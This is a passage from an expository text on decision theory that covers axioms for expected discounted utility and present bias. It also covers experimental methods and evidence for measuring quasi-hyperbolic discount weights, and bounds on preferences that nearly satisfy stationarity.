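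But a short list of axioms is not a reason for a person to accept them. Chew and Epstein offer a more substantial argument, although they did not set out to defend expected utility. They start with someone who ranks sure consumption streams by an exponentially discounted sum, and whose preferences do not change when all consumption is multiplied by the same factor. They then add two main axioms for lotteries over streams:

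- **Recursivity:** suppose two plans give the same consumption now and the same possible consumption levels next period, with the same chances. If the person will find the first plan at least as good next period whichever level occurs, they find it at least as good today.
- **Ordinal dominance:** if one plan has at least as high a chance as another of producing a stream at least as good as any given sure stream, the person finds it at least as good.

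With some technical conditions, these axioms imply that the person maximises the expected value of the discounted sum. By ordinal dominance, only the probability distribution of total discounted utility matters. Recursivity implies that the ranking of these distributions satisfies independence. Given the conditions on scale and timing, the person must then rank them by expected value. Such a person is indifferent to correlation, so they satisfy mixture independence for independent draws.

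Ordinal dominance is a strong argument against a curved φ. The person described earlier, who multiplies the values of v in two periods, violates it if they ignore correlation. For example, a coin toss might give them either (1, 0.25) or (0.25, 1), where the numbers are the values of v for sure outcomes. Each period's lottery has an expected value of 0.625, so they value the gamble at 0.625², or about 0.39. The sure stream (0.51, 0.51) is worth 0.26, so they choose the gamble. Yet whichever way the coin lands, they get a stream worth 0.25, which is worse for them than the sure one.

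Someone who doesn't ignore correlation can avoid this mistake. The person who maximises the expected square root of total utility satisfies ordinal dominance but violates recursivity. So someone can reject mixture independence without choosing a dominated gamble, though they may give up some consistency over time.

Chew and Epstein regard expected utility as too inflexible and treat their theorem as a reason to weaken one of the two axioms. They keep ordinal dominance and replace recursivity with stationarity, which applies only when next period's consumption is certain. A person can then give extra weight to bad totals of discounted utility, which separates risk aversion from substitution, but the person may later want to change plans. Epstein and Stanley Zin instead keep recursivity and give up ordinal dominance. Stanca's calibration uses their preferences.

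The theorem also does not answer the original objection about complementary periods, because it assumes that the person already ranks sure streams by a sum, which excludes the language student. Recursivity as stated here also assumes that past consumption does not affect later preferences, which excludes habits. The theorem can, however, justify the step from an additive ranking of sure streams to a single function for risk and substitution.

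Even that justification applies only to exponential discounting. Recursivity combines time consistency with time invariance, and a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β below 1 cannot have both. Defending mixture independence with this theorem therefore requires assuming no present bias.

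## Measuring the weights and testing the axioms

If a person satisfies mixture independence, the comparison that makes the weights unique can also measure them. An experimenter offers a chance λ of a good outcome in each of periods s and t, with separate draws, and varies λ until the person finds this as good as a certain good outcome in period t alone. All other outcomes are bad. At that point, whatever the utility function,

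w(s)/w(t) = (1−λ)/λ.

Suppose a person values a good outcome in period 1 alone the same as a 0.601 chance of good outcomes in both periods 1 and 2, and values a good outcome in period 2 alone the same as a 0.513 chance of good outcomes in both periods 2 and 3. The weight of period 2 is then 0.399/0.601 = 0.664 times that of period 1, and the weight of period 3 is 0.487/0.513 = 0.949 times that of period 2. This gives δ of about 0.95 and β of about 0.70 (0.664/0.949). An exponential discounter would give the same chance in both comparisons.

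The answers have to be quite precise. If a list of choices raises λ in steps of one percentage point, the experimenter learns only that the two chances lie between 0.60 and 0.61 and between 0.51 and 0.52. That puts δ between 0.92 and 0.96 and β between 0.67 and 0.72. Comparing periods that are further apart narrows the range for δ. For periods 2 and 12, this person's λ lies between 0.62 and 0.63, which puts δ between 0.948 and 0.952 if δ is constant over those ten periods.

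### Wrong readings

One can check the method by asking about each period separately. If a chance λ of good in both periods is valued the same as good in period 1 alone for sure, and a chance λ′ the same as good in period 2 alone for sure, mixture independence requires λ + λ′ = 1. This is because an equal mixture of the two sure options is an even chance of good in both periods, so λ and λ′ must average one half.

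A person who maximises the expected square root of total utility and weights both periods equally values a certain good outcome in one period at 1, and independent chances λ of a good outcome in each period at 2λ − 0.59λ². The person is indifferent between the two at λ = 0.608. If the certain outcome is in period 1, an experimenter would infer that period 2 has only 64% of the weight of period 1. If it is in period 2, the answer is again 0.608, which implies the reverse. The two answers add up to 1.22 rather than 1, so mixture independence fails. If a single draw determined the outcome in both periods, the person would answer 0.707, and the inferred weight of period 2 would fall to 41% of that of period 1.

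Comparing a chance of good in period 1 alone with the certainty of good in period 2 alone avoids this particular mistake. Good never occurs in both periods, so interaction between the periods does not affect the comparison, and this person correctly reports equal weights.

A special liking for certainty distorts the answers to both kinds of question. Suppose someone has β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 but treats every chance p below 1 as 0.7p. Their answers to the original two questions are 0.858 and 0.733, which an experimenter would read as δ = 0.37 and β = 0.45. Halving every chance reveals the distortion, because mixture independence requires λ to stay the same. This person values a 50% chance of good in period 1 the same as a 30% chance of good in both periods, so λ falls from 0.858 to 0.30/0.50, or about 0.60. The halved version gives the right weights in this example, but only because the person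 distorts all chances below 1 in the same proportion.

### Varying dates instead of chances

Lotteries are not the only way to keep the utility function out of the calculation. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki turn their annuity axiom into a method that uses only sure outcomes. They fix two rewards, such as one ice cream and two, and vary when the later rewards arrive. A typical question offers these options:

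- **Patient:** one ice cream in period 1 and two in each of periods 7 and 8.
- **Impatient:** two in period 1 and one in each of periods 7 and 8.

The patient option gives up u(2) − u(1) now and gains the same amount in each of two later periods. The person therefore chooses it if β(δ^6 + δ^7) is at least 1, however much better two ice creams are than one. Further questions move the two later periods further into the future until the person switches to the impatient option. A second list of questions delays everything by one period, which cancels β and leaves a condition on δ alone.

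Montiel Olea and Strzalecki work through one possible pattern of answers. In the second list, where the early reward comes in period 2, the person is patient when the later ones come in periods 26 and 27 but not in periods 38 and 39. Therefore

δ^24 + δ^25 ≥ 1 ≥ δ^36 + δ^37,

which puts δ between 0.972 and 0.981. In the first list, the person is patient for periods 7 and 8 but not for periods 13 and 14. Combined with the range for δ, this puts β between 0.565 and 0.712. These ranges describe one person with those two switch points, not the subjects in the experiment.

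With only two later rewards, the method cannot put a lower limit on β for someone whose β is below one half. Such a person values the two later rewards together at less than one immediate reward, however soon they come, and so always chooses the impatient option. A longer annuity would solve this and also give tighter bounds.

The method does not require expected utility, but it does require additive utility with the same u in every period.

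#### The online pilot

Montiel Olea and Strzalecki tried the method on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, with hypothetical money and hypothetical ice cream. They paid $5 for a questionnaire that took about five minutes. They report 1,277 participants, but this seems to be the number of completed questionnaires. About 640 people answered each version and 548 answered both, so there were roughly 730 different people.

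| | Money | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the checks on understanding and on preferring more to less | 502 | 503 |
| Of these, had a single switch point | 336 (67%) | 444 (88%) |
| Present bias (β below 1) | at least 10% | at least 10% |
| Future bias (β above 1) | at least 30% | at least 10% |

The last two rows are minimum shares because many subjects never switched. Someone who is patient throughout both lists could have β on either side of 1. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki kept these subjects because they had no principled reason to drop them, so the uncertainty about β is large.

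Montiel Olea and Strzalecki dropped people who switched more than once, including a third of the money sample, so the estimates describe only those who remained. An impatient person with additive utility switches at most once in each list, so the people dropped either answered carelessly or violated the model. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki call the study a proof of concept. Its most useful result is probably the high proportion of future bias, which an experimenter who assumes β ≤ 1 would miss. Takeuchi (2011), in *Non-parametric test of time consistency*, also found future bias in many subjects, in a laboratory experiment that likewise estimated discounting independently of utility.

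### Choosing again four weeks later

Neither method shows whether people keep to their plans. Halevy tested this with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, whom he could find again because they had to attend weekly tutorials. The students chose between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later, and made similar choices with $10. Their switch points give the three amounts defined earlier: A for a delay starting today, B for a delay starting in four weeks and judged today, and C for the same delay as B but judged when it starts.

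In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether a student's original choice or the new one counted for the later payments. Students might have repeated their answers to reduce the risk from the toss, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Halevy therefore ran a second version in which students chose again after five weeks and only the new choice counted. They did not know in advance that they would choose again. The table shows the results for $100.

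| Amounts that agree | Property satisfied | Main experiment | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = B = C | All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| A = B only | Stationarity | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| B = C only | Time consistency | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| A = C only | Time invariance | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| None | None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |
| Total | | 117 | 59 |

Most students had stationary preferences in both versions. Of the 51 in the main experiment who did not, only 22 showed present bias. The other 29 were more patient about a delay that started immediately than about one that started later. In the second version, 15 of the 25 students without stationary preferences showed present bias.

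The quasi-hyperbolic model with time invariance requires A to equal C and exceed B, and only three of the 117 students fitted that pattern. The average amounts in the main experiment were $103.68 for A, $104.21 for B and $104.92 for C. A differed significantly from C at the 5% level, but not from B. On average, then, the students became less patient between the two sessions, which a discount function that depends only on delay cannot explain.

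Halevy suggests that some of them needed cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 in every row on at least one of the two dates, and only four of them made the same choices on both. The lists also stop too early to measure strong present bias. If utility is linear over these sums and β is 0.9, even $110 next week is worth at most $99 now, so someone with β = 0.9 gives the same answers as someone with β = 0.5.

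A student who doubts that the experimenter will pay also has a reason other than taste to take immediate money. If the doubt concerns only the first few weeks, the student plans to wait later and does, so A exceeds B and B equals C. Eight students showed this pattern in the main experiment.

### Does impatience change only once?

In the quasi-hyperbolic formula, impatience changes only at the first step. Chark and colleagues, whose findings led Anchugina to consider semi-hyperbolic weights, tested this by offering only delayed payments. Their subjects chose between $100 after 2 days and a larger sum after 9 days, then between payments after 31 and 38 days, and finally between payments after 301 and 308 days. For each pair of dates, a list offered ten larger sums, from $101 to $128. One randomly selected choice determined the payment, which was made with a post-dated Hong Kong cheque.

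If the present lasts less than two days, quasi-hyperbolic discounters should switch at the same sum in all three lists. The table shows what the 64 subjects in the published tabulations did.

| Lists compared | Same switch point | Less discounting in the later list | More discounting in the later list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–9 and 31–38 days | 39 | 18 | 7 |
| 31–38 and 301–308 days | 47 | 13 | 4 |
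| 2–9 and 301–308 days | 35 | 23 | 6 |

This is reasonable evidence that impatience declines after the first few days, but weaker evidence for Chark and colleagues' conclusion that it is constant afterwards. Among subjects whose answers changed, those who discounted less later outnumbered the others by 18 to 7 in the first comparison and by 13 to 4 in the second. A sign test gives p-values of about 0.04 and 0.05. Fewer subjects changed their answers in the second comparison, but most of them changed in the same direction as in the first, as we would expect if some were hyperbolic discounters.

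### Estimates of β

*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combines 86 studies and provides the most comprehensive published estimates of β. For money, the estimate is 0.938 after correcting for selective reporting (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards, it is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), with no sign of selective reporting. Present bias is stronger for decisions about work than for those about money, but weaker than for those about rewards such as real consumption.

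With δ = 0.95, a β of 0.938 reverses choices between 1 unit of utility and a later reward worth between 1.05 and 1.12 units. With β = 0.75, the upper limit rises to 1.40. In the mixture method, a β of 0.938 would raise λ for periods 1 and 2 only from 0.513 to 0.529, a difference that a list in steps of one percentage point could barely detect.

Choices between payments can be expected to show little present bias, because a person who can borrow and save need not spend a payment on the day it arrives. These choices may reflect the interest rates the person faces rather than their impatience. Juice and effort are harder to move between dates. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki cite a study in which thirsty subjects choosing juice or water had an average β of about 0.52. They also cite Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, who found a β of 0.98 for money and between 0.87 and 0.90 for effort. Halevy objects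 that subjects in the second study made their early decisions about effort in the laboratory and their later ones online, so the setting changed as well as the date.

Other reviews suggest caution about the gap. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, examined 220 estimates from 28 articles, all from experiments in which subjects divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. The type of reward explained more of the variation than any other factor, but its effect weakened once they corrected for selective reporting. *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2026), a bachelor's thesis, covers 1,050 estimates from 130 studies. The simple average of these estimates is 0.919, and corrections for publication bias raise it to between 0.95 and 0.99.

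The thesis also finds higher estimates of β in studies that allow for curved utility, as one would expect. Suppose a person has u(x) = √x, β = 0.938 and no long-run discounting. Then $100 now is as good as about $114 next period, and an experimenter who assumes linear utility would calculate β as 100/114, or 0.88.

Many researchers measure risk aversion with lotteries and use the result to correct discount rates. This correction works only if the same function governs both risk and substitution over time. *Avoiding the Curves* (Laury, McInnes and colleagues, 2012) proposes a single task that yields discount rates whatever the form of the utility function, without a separate measure of risk attitude.

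All these figures are averages, so a mean β slightly below 1 could mean that nearly everyone has a slight present bias, or that some people have a strong present bias and others have a future bias. The individual results from the online pilot and from Halevy's students make the second explanation more plausible, at least for money.

### Testing the axioms one at a time

Testing the quasi-hyperbolic formula requires a separate test for each axiom. A low estimate of β does not show that the formula is right, because one can calculate β from any two ratios of weights.

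| Axiom | A possible test | What a violation would show |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | Offer three streams in pairs and look for a cycle | No function U represents the choices |
| Mixture independence | Halve every chance in both options, or check that λ + λ′ = 1 | No weighted sum with a mixture-linear u fits |
| Monotonicity | Find a lottery as good as $40 when each fills every period, then swap them in one period only | The periods do not share one utility function |
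| Impatience | Offer the better of two outcomes first or second | δ is at least 1, if stationarity holds |
| Stationarity | Add the same delay to two options, one of them immediate | The weights are not exponential |
| Stationarity from period 2 | Add the same delay to two options that both lie in the future | The weights are not quasi-hyperbolic |
| Early bias | Balance a trade-off between periods 2 and 3, then move it to periods 1 and 2 | β is above 1, if the person then prefers the more patient option |

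When mixture independence fails, two further tests help to locate the cause. If replacing an outcome that both streams share changes the preference, joint independence fails, so the periods interact. If halving the chances in streams that differ in only one period changes the preference, the problem is the attitude to risk. A person may fail both tests, or may pass both and still violate mixture independence because they use different functions for risk and for substitution over time, so the check on λ + λ′ is worth making anyway.

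The table omits mixture continuity and convergence because no finite set of choices can refute them. Someone who uses period 2 only to break ties violates mixture continuity, but answers any finite questionnaire just like someone who gives period 2 a small enough positive weight. Similarly, however late an experimenter cuts off a stream, a later cut-off might still satisfy the convergence axiom.

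The other tests have to allow for error, because one cycle among three choices may be a mistake. Repeating the questions shows how often a person contradicts themselves when the options haven't changed.

### When the axioms nearly hold

*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* quantifies how far preferences can be from a standard formula when they violate an axiom only slightly.

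One of its results, on mixture independence for acts, also applies to a finite number of periods. The result treats a stream as a sequence of utilities, and assumes that utility has no upper limit and that preferences are continuous and monotonic. A stream's constant equivalent is the level of utility that would be just as good if received in every period. If the constant equivalent of an equal mixture of two streams is always within ε of the average of their constant equivalents, then there is one set of weights for which the weighted average of any stream's utilities is within 2ε of its constant equivalent.

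The condition must hold at all scales, which excludes a person who prefers smooth streams and gives the future a weight of 0.4 when it is better than the present and 0.5 when it is worse. For the streams (1, 0) and (0, 1), this person values the mixture at 0.05 more than the average of their values. If both streams are a hundred times larger, the difference is 5, so no single ε bounds the difference at every scale.

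The result for stationarity concerns single payments and assumes that the utility of money is linear. Let d(t) be the weight of a payment after a delay of t, so that d(0) = 1 and d(t) = D(t + 1). Ask the person for two amounts:

- Y, to be paid after a delay of s + t, is as good as $100 after a delay of t.
- Z, to be paid after a delay of s, is as good as $100 now.

Stationarity requires Y = Z. In general, the ratio between them is

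Z/Y = d(s + t)/[d(s)d(t)].

Suppose this ratio lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε for all delays s and t. Then there is a constant γ such that, at every delay,

|log(d(t)/γ^t)| ≤ ε.

For example, suppose both delays are one year, Y = $105 and Z = $112, so the ratio is about 1.067. If the ratio is no further from 1 at any other pair of delays, then ε is 0.067 and the person's weights are within about 7% of exponential weights at every delay.

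Quasi-hyperbolic weights come close to this limit. Their ratio is 1/β whenever both delays are positive. With β = 0.7, ε is about 0.43, so the bound allows the weights to differ from exponential ones by a factor of up to 1.54, and the actual factor is 1.43.

Violations that fade fast enough must be zero. Suppose the weights decline towards zero and the ratio Z/Y differs from 1 by at most a constant times d(s + t). As t grows with s fixed, Z/Y approaches 1, so d(s + t)/d(t) approaches d(s). Adding a delay of s and then a delay of r therefore multiplies a remote weight by nearly d(s)d(r), and adding both at once multiplies it by nearly d(s + r). These two factors must agree in the limit, so d(s + r) = d(s)d(r), and the weights are exactly exponential.

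An experimenter cannot check the ratio at every delay, and checking only short delays can be very misleading. Suppose a person has the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + 0.01t), with t in weeks. For s = t = 10, the ratio is 1.21/1.20, or about 1.008, which hardly any experiment could distinguish from 1. For s = t = 1,000, it is about 5.8, and it keeps growing with the delay, so no ε satisfies the condition. Exponential weights with γ = 0.99 closely match this person's weights over the first ten weeks. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, the person's weight is 0.09 and the exponential weight is 0.00004.
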